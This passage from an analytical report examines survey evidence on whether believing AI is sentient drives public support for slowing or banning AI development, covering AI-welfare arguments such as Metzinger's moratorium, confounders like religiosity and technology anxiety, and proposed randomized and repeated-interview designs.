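| People who are already afraid of AI are quicker to see a mind in it and also want it slowed | Their fear and policy views would stay the same |
| People who want AI slowed come to see it as dangerous, and then start to see a mind in it | Their fear and policy views would stay the same |

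The data can't show which of these three explanations is correct. Leaving trust aside, if belief has a correlation of 0.2 with perceived risk, which has a correlation of 0.49 with slowdown support, all three explanations predict a correlation of 0.098 between belief and slowdown support that vanishes when perceived risk is held fixed. A larger sample would measure these correlations more precisely, but it wouldn't distinguish the explanations. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test causal relationships with these data. They also didn't control for general anxiety about technology or for religiosity, either of which might influence belief, perceived risk and slowdown support.

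The direction of causation is just as uncertain for trust. People might trust AI because they see a mind in it, or they might see a mind in it because they use it and trust it. Colombatto and colleagues cite research in which reading as few as three of ChatGPT's answers led people to attribute more mental capacities to it. Their own study randomized the order of the tasks. People who received the advice before rating ChatGPT's consciousness gave it an average of 24, compared with 19 for those who rated it first. The difference was barely significant, and a second statistical test was inconclusive. But if using AI increases both belief and trust, the two will be correlated even if neither affects the other.

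Random assignment solves part of this problem. The Corion experiments randomly selected which participants read about a sentient machine, so any average difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce must come from the description. But perceived harm was not randomly assigned. Its correlations of 0.45 to 0.58 with support for bans, like the correlations in the AIMS data, are among people who already differed in other ways.

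A fuller test would randomly assign participants to read evidence that current AI is or is not sentient and, separately, evidence that AI is dangerous or safe. The first comparison would show whether belief in sentience changes fear, trust and policy views, and the second whether fear changes policy views. The researchers would need to ask about slowing AI development in general, which the Corion experiments did not do. They would also need a large sample because the effects of belief on policy could be small.

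## Concern for the welfare of AI as a reason to restrict it

People can also want to restrict AI for the AI's own sake. Someone who thinks machines can suffer, or soon will, may want companies to stop making them, just as someone might want breeders to stop producing flat-faced dogs that struggle to breathe. This reasoning applies even to a machine that could never hurt anyone.

### The argument for a moratorium

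Thomas Metzinger's proposed moratorium until 2050, which he called for in 2021, would cover the development of "synthetic phenomenology", or artificially created conscious experience. The Sentience Institute gives his reason as the risk of creating new forms of suffering. To get from that risk to a moratorium, the argument needs four premises:

1. Artificial systems could have conscious experiences, including painful ones, and research could produce such systems before 2050.
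2. Suffering matters morally even if the one who suffers is a machine.
3. Nobody can reliably tell whether a given system suffers, so developers could cause a lot of suffering before anyone noticed, especially since software is easy to copy.
4. Waiting until 2050 would cost less than taking that risk.

Experts disagree about how close artificial consciousness is. *AI systems must not confuse users about their sentience or moral status* explains that, on some leading theories, developers might only need to make incremental changes or combine existing technologies in the right way to create it. Other theories require biological or functional conditions that machines may never meet. The welfare argument for a moratorium doesn't require certainty that AI could be conscious, but if the stricter theories are right, there would be no conscious AI for a moratorium to protect.

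This disagreement also affects how much a moratorium would restrict. If small changes to current systems could make them conscious, a ban on any research that risks this would cover much of ordinary AI development and slow the whole field. But if consciousness requires something very different from today's computers, the ban would leave most companies unaffected. Two people who both accept Metzinger's conclusion could therefore disagree about whether to slow AI development.

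A person can accept the second premise while thinking that artificial beings count for less than humans. They only need to think that the suffering of artificial beings matters enough to be worth the trouble of preventing.

The premise about detection may be too strong. *Why the Epistemic Objection Against Using Sentience as Criterion of Moral Status* argues that some animals and AI systems are more likely to be sentient than others, and that there are reasonable ways to make decisions under this uncertainty. If so, a government could restrict only the systems most likely to be sentient. But rough probabilities could also strengthen the case for a moratorium, since even a 5% chance that a system suffers is serious if a company plans to run a million copies of it.

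A moratorium could prevent sentient AI from having good lives as well as bad ones. Someone who gives happiness and suffering equal weight would need a reason to expect more suffering than happiness to support a moratorium on these grounds. A moratorium might also block research that could show which systems are conscious. The Sentience Institute mentions a different response to the same problem, a 2023 open letter in which the Association for Mathematical Consciousness Science called for including consciousness research in AI development.

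Pauketat and colleagues note in the 2021 report that Metzinger's call partly inspired the three-ban AIMS caution index. Bullock and colleagues used only the sentience ban from that index, and counted it as "stronger" regulation for managing risks to society. A proposal originally meant to protect AI therefore became part of a scale about protecting people. The survey question includes no reason or end date for the ban, and respondents can agree with it without accepting any of the four premises.

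### What the public says about harming AI

Most Americans say people shouldn't hurt an AI that can suffer, but fewer support giving it legal rights. The table combines results from the 2021 wave, which Pauketat and colleagues summarize, with 2023 results from Anthis and colleagues and the Sentience Institute. The percentages leave out people with no opinion.

| Statement | Survey | Agree |
|---|---|---|
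| Sentient AI deserves protection from people who enjoy inflicting pain on it | 2021 | 81.6% |
| Sentient AI deserves respect | 2021 | 74.9% |
| If a large language model develops the capacity to suffer, we must not cause it unnecessary suffering | 2023 supplement | 67.9% |
| Support welfare standards for sentient AI | 2021 | 59.0% |
| Support a ban on applications that put AI welfare at risk | 2023 | 56.0% |
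| Support campaigns against the exploitation of AI | 2023 supplement | 53% |
| Sentient AI deserves to be in the moral circle | 2021 | 48.3% |
| Support welfare standards for AI in general | 2023 supplement | 43% |
| Support legal rights for sentient AI | 2023 | 37.7% |
| AI welfare is one of the most important social issues | 2021 | 30.3% |

Support for legal rights barely changed between the first two waves, from 37.2% in 2021 to 37.7% in 2023.

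The statement begins with "if", so someone who is certain that language models will never suffer can still agree with it. The 67.9% therefore doesn't measure how many people worry about AI suffering now. The statement is also only about "unnecessary" suffering, which few people would defend. It is more surprising that about a third of those with an opinion didn't agree.

People also seem to care whether the AI is sentient. Support for welfare standards was 59% when the question specified sentient AI and 43% when it covered all AI. The two questions come from surveys with different themes in different years, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

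None of these statements is about whether anyone should create sentient AI. People who want sentient AI treated well may still be happy for companies to build it, just as a farmer may support rules against cruelty to pigs and still want to raise more of them.

### Whether people who care about AI support the bans

The published AIMS results don't show that people with more concern for AI's welfare support the sentience ban more often, which we would expect if this concern were a major reason for supporting it. Pauketat and colleagues found that caution was unrelated to moral consideration of AI in 2021 and associated with less moral consideration in the supplement.

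The "world-making" paper gives the sizes of several related correlations. Pauketat and colleagues combined the 2021 and 2023 waves of the main survey, which had 2,401 respondents. The survey asked people to imagine a future in which sentient AI is widespread and to rate from 1 to 5 how much each of six statements would apply. On average, people gave the highest rating to researchers using AI as a test subject (3.43), followed by exploitation of its labor (3.25), and the lowest to cruelty (2.79).

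The table shows how these forecasts correlate with mind perception and with support for the three bans in the caution index.

| | Mind perception | Support for the three bans |
|---|---|---|
| People will exploit AI for its labor | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| People will treat AI cruelly | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Researchers will use AI as a test subject | 0.34 | −0.04 |
| AI welfare will be an important social issue | 0.49 | −0.11 |
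| Advocacy for AI rights will be necessary | 0.51 | −0.14 |
| It will be important to reduce the share of unhappy AI | 0.44 | −0.06 |
| AI may be harmful to people (perceived threat) | −0.15 | 0.47 |

People who see more mind in current AI are more likely both to expect that future AI will be mistreated and to think that its welfare will matter. These beliefs should make Metzinger's argument persuasive. But the same people are slightly less supportive of the bans (a correlation of −0.12), and people who expect exploitation or cruelty are no more supportive than anyone else. Differences in perceived threat account for about 22% of the variation in support for the bans, while no forecast accounts for more than about 2%.

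The −0.12 from the main survey also helps explain the supplement's negative link between mind perception and caution. The main survey's index didn't include the ten capacities that the supplement added, so they can't be the only cause of that link.

These forecasts are imperfect measures of moral concern. A person could predict that AI welfare will be an important social issue because they expect other people to be vocal about it. The question about reducing the share of unhappy AI probably best reflects respondents' own values, and its correlation with support for the bans is almost zero.

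One result does fit the welfare argument. When the researchers controlled for demographic traits, perceived threat, mind perception and several other measures, people who were more supportive of the bans expected more cruelty. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that these people may recognize that developing sentient AI could lead to cruelty. The effect is tiny, with a one-standard-deviation rise in support for the bans associated with a rise of 0.05 standard deviations in expected cruelty. It doesn't appear in the simple correlation, probably because supporters of the bans also tend to see less mind in AI and to be more conservative, and both are associated with expecting less cruelty.

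The experiments with the fictional assistant Corion test the argument more directly, because they changed people's moral concern. Pauketat and colleagues found that describing an AI as sentient increased moral consideration more than describing it as autonomous did. If moral concern made people want the bans, describing Corion as sentient should have increased support for them. It did so in only the smallest of the three experiments that tested this. However, the description of Corion's pleasure in the breeze may have made people think of the good experiences that a sentient AI could have.

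Pauketat and colleagues suggest that there may be a trade-off between attention to AI's risks and concern for AI itself. If so, a campaign that wins support for a ban by emphasizing danger could make people less likely to support it for the AI's sake. Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge in the 2023 report that the declines in support for protecting AI between 2021 and 2023 were not significant, so the evidence for a change over time is weak.

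All of this is evidence that welfare is not the main reason people support the bans, but it could still be the reason for some. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 40 care a lot about AI's welfare. Of these 40, 15 support a ban to prevent AI from suffering and another 8 support it out of fear. Of the 60 who care less, 42 support it. Support is lower among people who care a lot (58%) than among everyone else (70%), even though 15 of the 65 supporters want to prevent AI from suffering.

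### Bans on hybrids and enhanced humans

More people support the bans on robot-human hybrids and AI-enhanced humans than the ban on sentient AI.

| Proposed global ban on developing | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot-human hybrids | 64.6% | 67.8% |
| AI-enhanced humans | 63.4% | 65.8% |
| Sentience in AI | 57.7% | 61.5% |

Concern about AI suffering doesn't readily explain this order. Giving a person an AI implant doesn't create a new being that can suffer, because the person already could. A hybrid might count as a new being, but someone concerned about new kinds of suffering should still worry more about sentient AI than about enhanced humans.

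People also tend to give similar answers to all three questions. Pauketat and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of how consistently people answer related questions) of 0.87 for the three bans. If the answers to each question vary about equally, the average correlation between pairs of questions is about 0.69. This suggests that a person's views on the three bans mostly have the same causes. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, could also explain part of the correlation, since the three questions are worded almost identically.

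The Sentience Institute speculates about several possible causes other than fear of AI in general. One is that people want to protect human distinctiveness. They may see sentience as belonging to humans, and object to sentient machines for the same reason they object to mixing humans with machines. This would explain why the ban on hybrids is the most popular. It also fits the supplement's finding that 59% opposed uploading human minds to computers. Pauketat and colleagues cite experiments in which robots that looked more human, or outperformed humans, seemed more threatening and increased opposition to robotics development.

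However, feeling a threat to human identity doesn't always make people less concerned for AI. The world-making paper cites a 2022 study by Pauketat and Anthis in which people who felt this threat strongly also saw more mind in AI, and people who felt it moderately were more supportive of AI rights.

Another possible cause is prejudice against beings that aren't made of biological material, which researchers call substratism. The Sentience Institute suggests that people may also fear a kind of contamination when biological and non-biological material mix. This could explain opposition to hybrids, but it is a less convincing explanation for opposition to sentient AI. One of the two AIMS statements about substratism is that humans have the right to use artificial beings however they want, and someone who believes this has no obvious reason to stop companies from building machines that feel.

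Status quo bias, a preference for things as they are, could also explain why majorities support all three bans while no majority supports giving AI legal rights, which would be a big change. It fits less well with the majority support for welfare standards, which would also be new. Analysts could test it by asking about technology that already exists, such as AI-powered hearing aids and prosthetic limbs. The Sentience Institute presumes that respondents have more futuristic devices in mind. If people oppose only devices that are new to them, familiarity probably matters more than any principle about mixing humans and machines.

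AIMS doesn't ask people why they support the sentience ban, and Pauketat and colleagues call for research on this in the 2021 report. Two follow-up questions could separate some of the reasons by asking supporters whether they would still want the ban if sentient AI could never harm people, and whether they would still want it if sentient AI could never suffer.

| Only reason for supporting the ban | If AI could never harm people | If AI could never suffer |
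|---|---|---|
| Fear of AI | Would drop support | Would keep it |
| Concern for AI's welfare | Would keep it | Would drop support |
| Human distinctiveness, prejudice or status quo bias | Would keep it | Would keep it |

Many people would have more than one reason, and some would struggle to imagine a machine certain to be safe or happy. Their answers would still be more informative than another correlation between broad indexes.

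### Wanting both a ban and rights

Some people want sentient AI to have legal rights and also want to ban anyone from making it. These positions are compatible, even though people usually want rights for groups they like and bans on things they dislike. Similarly, someone can want to ban the breeding of flat-faced dogs and also want the dogs that already exist to get good veterinary care.

A ban on creating sentient AI is compatible with rights for any that exists, unless those rights include something the ban forbids, such as a right for an AI to make new sentient copies of itself. If the ban works perfectly, there will be no sentient AI to protect. If a company breaks the ban or makes a sentient system by accident, the rights will protect that system. A person who thinks ChatGPT is already sentient could want both immediately, to protect ChatGPT and to prevent companies from making more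 systems like it.

The separate percentages don't show how many people hold both views. In 2021, 37.2% of people with an opinion supported legal rights for sentient AI and 57.7% supported the sentience ban, so possibly nobody supported both. But a weaker form of protection had more support. After allowing for typical numbers of people with no opinion, about 67% of the whole sample agreed that sentient AI deserves protection from people who enjoy hurting it, and about 49% supported the ban, so at least about 16% must have agreed with both.

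## Technology anxiety, religiosity and other shared causes

Believing that AI is sentient could change someone's views on policy by making them fear AI or care about its welfare. But a confounder, such as general unease about technology, could also lead people both to believe AI is sentient and to support restricting it.

A trait can distort the link only if it correlates with both opinions. If conservatives want more bans than liberals but are just as likely to think AI is sentient, politics can't create a link or hide one. If a trait correlates with both opinions, the correlation it produces by itself is the product of those two correlations. The distortion is therefore positive when they have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs, and a negative distortion can hide a real positive link.

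Suppose that technology anxiety has a correlation of 0.3 with believing AI is sentient and 0.5 with wanting restrictions. By itself, anxiety would produce a correlation of 0.15 between the two opinions (0.3 × 0.5). If a survey finds a correlation of 0.20, the partial correlation is what remains when anxiety is held fixed:

r(BR, with A fixed) = [r(BR) − r(BA) × r(AR)] / √[(1 − r(BA)²) × (1 − r(AR)²)]

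B stands for belief, R for restriction and A for anxiety. The numerator is 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05. The denominator is √(0.91 × 0.75), or about 0.83, because holding anxiety fixed also removes some of the variation in each opinion. The result is about 0.06, so most of the original link came from anxiety.

If anxious people were less likely to think AI is sentient, with a correlation of −0.3, anxiety alone would produce a correlation of −0.15 between that belief and support for restrictions. If a survey then found no correlation between the two, controlling for anxiety would give a positive one of about 0.18.

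These calculations assume that the survey measures anxiety perfectly, which short scales can't do. For example, the AIMS measure of exposure to AI averages two questions whose answers correlate at 0.57, according to Bullock and colleagues. This implies a reliability of about 0.73, so roughly 73% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people. If a survey measured anxiety equally well, adjusting for it in the first example would leave a correlation of about 0.10 instead of 0.06. A shared cause may therefore still explain part of a link that remains after adjusting for it.

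### General anxiety about technology

A scale of general technology anxiety should use questions about technologies that hardly anyone thinks have minds, such as online banking or self-checkout machines. Questions about AI will also measure fears that come from thinking AI is sentient.

The AIMS questionnaires from 2021 and the 2023 supplement contain no scale of technology anxiety. The nearest substitute is a pair of questions in the supplement about uploading human minds to computers. Pauketat and colleagues gave respondents arguments on both sides, including that uploaded people could live longer and that they would no longer be truly human. Opposition to uploading might reflect general unease about technology, or just as well a religious or philosophical view of what a person is.

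Some indirect evidence suggests that general unease increases support for restrictions. People tend to give similar answers about all three bans in the AIMS caution index. An aversion to unfamiliar technology could explain this, but so could acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content.

It is harder to predict whether anxious people see more of a mind in AI or less. On one view, they are quicker to suspect that a machine has intentions. But fear could also make people less inclined to think that AI feels anything. Anthis and colleagues discuss the theory of moral typecasting, according to which people tend to see others either as agents who do good or harm or as patients who can be harmed, rather than as both. For example, people assume that someone they see as an agent feels less pain from an injury. If the theory extends to machines, people who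 see AI as a potential attacker may find it hard to imagine that it suffers.

Anxious people may also attribute some mental capacities to AI and not others. In the supplement's factor analysis, ratings of how much language models seek power had a loading of 0.86 on the self-direction factor but only 0.02 on the factor for feelings and emotions (a loading shows how strongly a rating reflects a factor). Someone could easily think that a chatbot wants power but has no feelings. If many anxious people think this, anxiety would correlate with high ratings for self-direction and with answering "no" to the question about sentience.

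The AIMS data fit the typecasting view better than the idea that fearful people see minds everywhere, at least for fear of AI. In the combined 2021 and 2023 waves, perceived threat correlated at −0.15 with mind perception and at 0.47 with support for the three bans. Multiplying these gives −0.07, more than half of the −0.12 correlation between mind perception and support for the bans. By the formula above, holding perceived threat fixed would shrink this correlation to about −0.06, so threat could account for about half of the negative link. General technology anxiety may show a different pattern, because a person can fear AI and be comfortable with other technology.

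That calculation also treats perceived threat as a confounder, when it could be a mediator. Pauketat and colleagues point out that feeling threatened might stop people from seeing a mind in language models, or that seeing one might make them feel less threatened.

Scales rarely separate a confounder from a mediator, as two imaginary respondents show. Dana has always disliked self-checkout machines, smart speakers and chatbots. Eli loves gadgets but became afraid of chatbots after deciding that one of them resented him. Both agree with the AIMS statement that robots/AIs "may be harmful to me personally", so they get the same score. An analyst who adjusts for perceived threat therefore treats them alike, even though Dana's fear came before any opinion about sentience and is a possible confounder, while Eli's fear resulted from his belief and is a mediator.

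A scale measuring anxiety about technology in general would distinguish Dana, who would score high, from Eli, who would score low. But it would miss a third respondent, Farah, who trusts every technology except AI and feared AI before she had any opinion about whether it was sentient. Her fear is a confounder too, so adjusting for general anxiety removes too little, while adjusting for fear of AI removes too much. If all these fears make people both more likely to believe AI is sentient and more supportive of restrictions, the effect of belief should lie between the two adjusted results, so reporting both would help.

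Bullock and colleagues did not control for general anxiety when they estimated the link between perceived risk and slowdown support, but this is probably not a serious problem. The simple correlation was 0.60. To produce all of it, general anxiety would have to correlate at about 0.77 with both perceived risk and slowdown support, which would make it almost the same thing as perceived risk. A correlation between belief in AI sentience and slowdown support is likely to be much smaller, so even a modest confounder could account for all of it.

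### Religiosity and spirits in machines

Religion could influence both opinions, though it isn't obvious in which direction. A religious person who believes that a mind requires a soul, and that only God can give one, has a reason to say that no AI is sentient, however well it talks. The same person might support a ban because trying to build a mind seems arrogant, or because it treats human beings as something a company could copy.

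In the 2021 wave, religiosity predicted only some of the moral attitudes that Pauketat and colleagues studied. In the 2023 supplement, five traits (age, gender, politics, exposure to AI and being religious) each predicted at least five of the eight attitude indexes. Only three of the eight indexes belong to the risk cluster, so religiosity must predict at least two in the morality cluster, which includes mind perception. Religiosity could distort the link between mind perception and caution only if it predicted both, which the count alone doesn't establish. No regression in the supplement uses the yes-or-no question about current sentience as an outcome.

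GovAI, an AI governance research organization, measured a related policy view, support for developing AI, in a 2019 report on American attitudes. In the report's *Appendix C*, people with no religious affiliation scored 0.16 standard deviations higher on this support than the comparison group, presumably Christians, with other demographic traits held fixed. Being a born-again Christian made no significant difference (−0.04).

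A gap of 0.16 standard deviations is small. If 22% of people are not religious, as in the 2024 national AIMS sample, it amounts to a correlation of only about 0.07 between being religious and being less supportive of AI development. Suppose that being religious has the same correlation with support for bans, and a fairly strong correlation of −0.3 with believing AI is sentient. Religion would then produce a correlation of −0.02 between the two opinions. Adjusting for religion would raise an observed correlation of 0.10 to about 0.13, so religion would be hiding only a small part of the link.

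A stronger link between religion and policy views would matter. If religiosity correlated at 0.3 with support for bans, the same calculation would raise the 0.10 correlation to about 0.21. A correlation of 0.3 is possible because wanting AI developed is not exactly the opposite of wanting a ban, and because affiliation is a crude measure of how much religion matters to someone, since many people who call themselves Christian rarely think about souls.

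The link between religion and belief in AI sentience is less certain. In late 2024, the national AIMS sample was more religious than the Prolific sample, and more of its respondents thought AI was already sentient (17%, compared with 11%). This could suggest that religious people are more likely to hold that belief, but religion could account for at most 3 of the 6 points. Even if everyone in the national sample who thought AI was sentient were religious, about 22% of its religious respondents would hold that belief. Applying that rate to the Prolific sample, which was 64% religious, gives 14%. The two samples also differ in many other ways.

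Some religious ideas are compatible with machines having minds. In animist traditions, natural objects and places can have spirits, and techno-animism extends this to artificial things. Pauketat and colleagues measured techno-animism by asking US respondents to rate two statements, one saying that there is a spirit in artificial beings and the other that such spirits can interact with those of people and of natural things. They based the measure on qualitative research in Japan that Jensen and Blok published in 2013.

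Americans who agreed more with these techno-animist statements tended to show more moral consideration for AI. Techno-animism predicted moral consideration more strongly and consistently than anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human qualities to nonhuman things. This is surprising because the anthropomorphism questions are much closer to measuring belief in AI sentience. They include how much consciousness the average robot has and how much emotion the average digital simulation has.

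Someone might believe that a robot has a spirit without believing that it can suffer, just as they might think a river has a spirit without expecting it to feel pain. But techno-animists at least lack the religious reason for ruling out machine minds, and they may be unusually willing to say that AI is sentient. They might support restricting AI because they oppose making new spirits carelessly, or see no need for restrictions because they find nothing unnatural in a machine with a mind.

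A survey that asks only whether people are religious combines these groups, so adjusting for the answer may not remove a false link. In this invented example, 60 of 100 people are religious. Within each of the three groups, support for a ban is the same among people who believe AI is sentient and those who don't.

| Group | People | Say AI is sentient | Support a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious, think only humans have souls | 40 | 4 (10%) | 30 (75%) |
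| Religious, think machines can have spirits | 20 | 8 (40%) | 10 (50%) |
| Not religious | 40 | 8 (20%) | 25 (62.5%) |

Among all 100 people, 60% of those who say AI is sentient support the ban, compared with 66% of the rest. This negative link is entirely spurious, because believing AI is sentient makes no difference to support within any group. Religion seems unrelated to the link, since 20% of both religious and nonreligious people say AI is sentient. Yet the link is stronger among religious people alone, where 58% of those who say AI is sentient support the ban, compared with 69% of the rest. To remove the link, an analyst would need survey questions about souls and spirits.

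These groups presumably differ in size between countries, so the distortion does too. A correction that works for the United States might be wrong for Japan, where animist ideas about technology may be more familiar. Jensen and Blok's research can show how people talk about spirits in machines, but not how many people in Japan who believe in them would support a ban. Anthis and colleagues say they hesitate to extrapolate from AIMS to other countries.

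Analysts could check the effect of religion with existing US data from the AIMS supplement. Bullock and colleagues used this data and controlled for demographic traits and exposure to AI, but not for religiosity, which the data also includes.

### Age, gender, politics and education

The table lists other traits that could distort the link. The numbers are standardized coefficients from Bullock and colleagues' first model, which included only demographic traits and exposure to AI. "None" marks a coefficient that was not statistically significant. "Unclear" means the AIMS regressions don't show the direction for belief in current sentience, because they don't use that belief as an outcome.

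| Trait | Belief in AI sentience | Slowdown support | Ban support | Distortion of the link | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being older | Unclear | 0.10 | 0.07 | Positive if older people believe more, negative if they believe less | Bullock and colleagues |
| Being female | Unclear | 0.14 | 0.17 | Positive if women believe more, negative if they believe less | Bullock and colleagues |
| Being conservative | Unclear | None (0.02) | 0.11 | Little for slowdown, either direction for bans | Bullock and colleagues |
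| More education | Unclear | None (0.03) | None (0.00) | Little or none | Bullock and colleagues |
| More exposure to AI | Probably positive | −0.16 | None (−0.06) | Negative | Bullock and colleagues |
| Acquiescence | Positive | Positive, but weakened by a reversed question | Positive | Positive | Pauketat and colleagues |

The gaps between women and men are about twice the gender coefficients, because the sample was about half women and a standard deviation of gender is therefore half the difference between the two groups. The coefficient of 0.14 means that women scored about 0.28 standard deviations higher on slowdown support, or about 0.4 points on the 7-point scale. This fits the 2019 regression, in which men scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than others on support for developing AI.

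Even so, these traits couldn't create a strong link between the two opinions. The demographic traits and exposure explained 8% of the variation in slowdown support and 6% in ban support. If they also explained 8% of the variation in belief in AI sentience, they could produce a correlation of at most 0.08 with slowdown support (√0.08 × √0.08) and 0.07 with ban support. The correlations would be that high only if the people predicted to be believers were exactly the people predicted to want restrictions. A correlation of 0.2 in a future cross-tabulation would need some other explanation, although one of 0.05 might not.

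Age shows how one influence can hide another. When the researchers controlled for trust but not perceived risk, age was almost unrelated to support for a slowdown (a coefficient of 0.03). When they added perceived risk, the coefficient rose to 0.09 and became significant. For bans, it rose from 0.01 to 0.08. Since perceived risk strongly predicts both kinds of support, the change implies that older people saw less risk in AI than younger people who trusted it equally. This had hidden their greater willingness to restrict AI at any given level of perceived risk. The same could happen with belief in AI sentience, so a small simple correlation with support for restrictions would not rule out a stronger link.

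The relationship between politics and views on AI development has changed direction over time. In GovAI's 2019 regression, Democrats were more supportive of developing AI than Republicans, by 0.20 standard deviations. In 2023, conservatives were more supportive of bans, while politics made no difference to support for a slowdown. By September 2026, Democrats were 22 points more likely than Republicans to say that AI was developing too fast. If Democrats had been more likely than Republicans to think AI was sentient throughout this period, politics could have weakened the link between believing AI is sentient and supporting restrictions in 2019 and strengthened it in 2026. Analysts should therefore estimate the adjustment for politics separately for each survey. However, the survey questions aren't equivalent, and support for developing AI could fall among Democrats for reasons specific to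 a particular company or president.

The link between education and attitudes toward AI development may also have changed. College graduates were 0.18 standard deviations more supportive of developing AI in the 2019 regression, but education didn't predict support for a slowdown or a ban in 2023. The 2019 college result wasn't just due to programmers, since the model controlled separately for programming experience, which had the largest positive coefficient of any trait (0.30).

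Acquiescence is the one trait in the table that almost certainly creates a positive link, and reversed questions help to detect it. Anthis and colleagues mention another problem, that people may take a survey on sentient AI as a sign that its creators take the issue seriously. Respondents who want to give the expected answer might then say both that AI could be sentient and that it should be developed carefully. Reversed questions are less useful here because these respondents would read them correctly and still give the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Anthis and colleagues suggest that the results could be different if a few AI questions were part of a broad survey on many subjects, where respondents would have fewer clues about the expected answer.

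Willingness to take surveys is also a problem, because weighting can't correct for it. If curious people who worry about technology are especially likely to take part, the link between believing AI is sentient and supporting restrictions could be stronger or weaker in the sample than among all adults.

### Exposure to AI

Exposure to AI is the trait most likely to hide a positive link between belief in AI sentience and support for restrictions, because people with more exposure tend to see more of a mind in AI and to want fewer restrictions. Exposure had a simple correlation of −0.21 with support for a slowdown and −0.12 with support for a ban. If it also correlated at 0.2 with belief in AI sentience, it would produce correlations of about −0.04 and −0.02 between that belief and the two kinds of support. This small effect could still matter, because the link itself may be small.

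In 2021, Pauketat and colleagues found that how often people interacted with AI or came across stories and information about it predicted five of six moral consideration indexes, but owning an AI or robotic device did not significantly predict moral consideration. The six indexes include caution and mind perception, so this exposure must have predicted at least one of those two.

Combining use of AI with reading about it in one measure of exposure may hide two opposite patterns. People who use a chatbot every day may start to think it has feelings and also oppose anything that would slow its next version, which would create a negative link between believing AI is sentient and supporting restrictions. Those who mostly read alarming news may also start to think AI has feelings but want it stopped, which would create a positive link. Averaging the two kinds of exposure could make exposure appear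 to have little effect on the link. AIMS asks about them separately, so an analyst could adjust for each.

Science fiction is another possible influence. Pauketat and colleagues speculate that stories with AI villains may increase perceptions of risk, but in the supplement, science fiction fans tended to trust AI more, have more positive emotions toward it, care more about how people treat it, and support a "bill of rights" for sentient AI. People who enjoy stories about robots may have liked the idea of robots to begin with.

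Treating exposure to AI as a confounder is a problem if people's views affect their exposure. Someone who concludes that AI is sentient may start reading more about it and talking to chatbots more often. Holding exposure fixed could then remove part of the belief's effect on policy views. Some people may also avoid AI because they want it restricted. A single survey can't distinguish these cases from those in which exposure came first.

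### Randomized information and repeated interviews

With random assignment, researchers don't have to measure every possible confounder, because religious people and anxious people will end up in each group at about the same rate.

Researchers have run experiments on related questions. Bullock and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Heinrich and Witko, which found that presenting AI automation as replacing jobs increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. Anthis and colleagues cite an experiment by Lima and co-authors that used examples of other nonhuman entities to increase support for AI rights, and they propose similar experiments on how people react to digital minds. The Corion experiments come closest to testing the effect of sentience on policy views, but they had participants read about a fictional assistant and gave them no reason to change their minds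 about existing AI.

The fuller test suggested earlier would try to change the belief itself by giving one group a text with evidence that current chatbots might be sentient and another group a text with evidence that they are not. Both texts could be accurate, since experts disagree.

Suppose 30% of the first group and 15% of the second say AI is sentient, while 63% of the first and 60% of the second support regulation that slows AI. The texts changed the beliefs of about 15 people in 100 and the policy views of about 3 in 100. If the texts affected policy views only by changing belief, believing AI is sentient increased support by about 20 points among the people whose belief changed (3 ÷ 15). A 3-point difference between the groups could therefore reflect a large effect on those people.

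If support is around 60%, such an experiment would need about 4,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. The texts would also have to avoid changing other opinions. An article on why a chatbot might have feelings will probably also make the chatbot sound impressive, and perhaps dangerous. A third group could read about equally impressive abilities with no mention of feelings. If support rose as much in that group as in the first, belief in sentience probably wouldn't be the cause.

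Interviewing the same people more than once lets researchers track how each person's opinions change. Traits that stay the same, such as lifelong religious views or a general dislike of technology, then can't produce a false link between changes in belief that AI is sentient and changes in support for restricting its development. The table shows invented figures for average support for slowing AI, on a scale from 1 to 7.

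| Belief that AI is sentient | Support in spring | Support in autumn | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes both times | 5.3 | 5.5 | +0.2 |
| No both times | 4.7 | 4.9 | +0.2 |
| No, then yes | 4.6 | 5.0 | +0.4 |
| Yes, then no | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |

People who believe AI is sentient in both seasons are 0.6 points more supportive of restricting AI development than people who believe it in neither. Support rises overall between the seasons, but only 0.2 points more than the general increase among people who start believing, and 0.2 points less among people who stop. Stable differences between people would account for the other 0.4 points of the gap, so a survey in either season alone would overstate the effect of belief.

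Repeated interviews would also let researchers measure fear in spring, before anyone's belief changes. They could then adjust for the fear that Dana and Farah already had without removing the fear that Eli developed later.

Interviewing the same people twice can't rule out every shared cause. Between the two interviews, a frightening news story could persuade someone both that AI is sentient and that its development should be slowed. Careless answers are also a bigger problem than in a single survey. If one person in 20 misreported their belief about sentience in each interview, about 95 in 1,000 would appear to have changed their minds even if nobody had. Most of the apparent changes might then be mistakes, which would make belief seem to have less effect than it does. Asking several questions about sentience each time, including the one about ChatGPT and the rating for feelings, would help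 researchers identify the real changes.

AIMS doesn't allow this kind of comparison, because each wave has new respondents. The institute could keep recruiting new people for its national estimates and separately invite a few thousand past respondents back.
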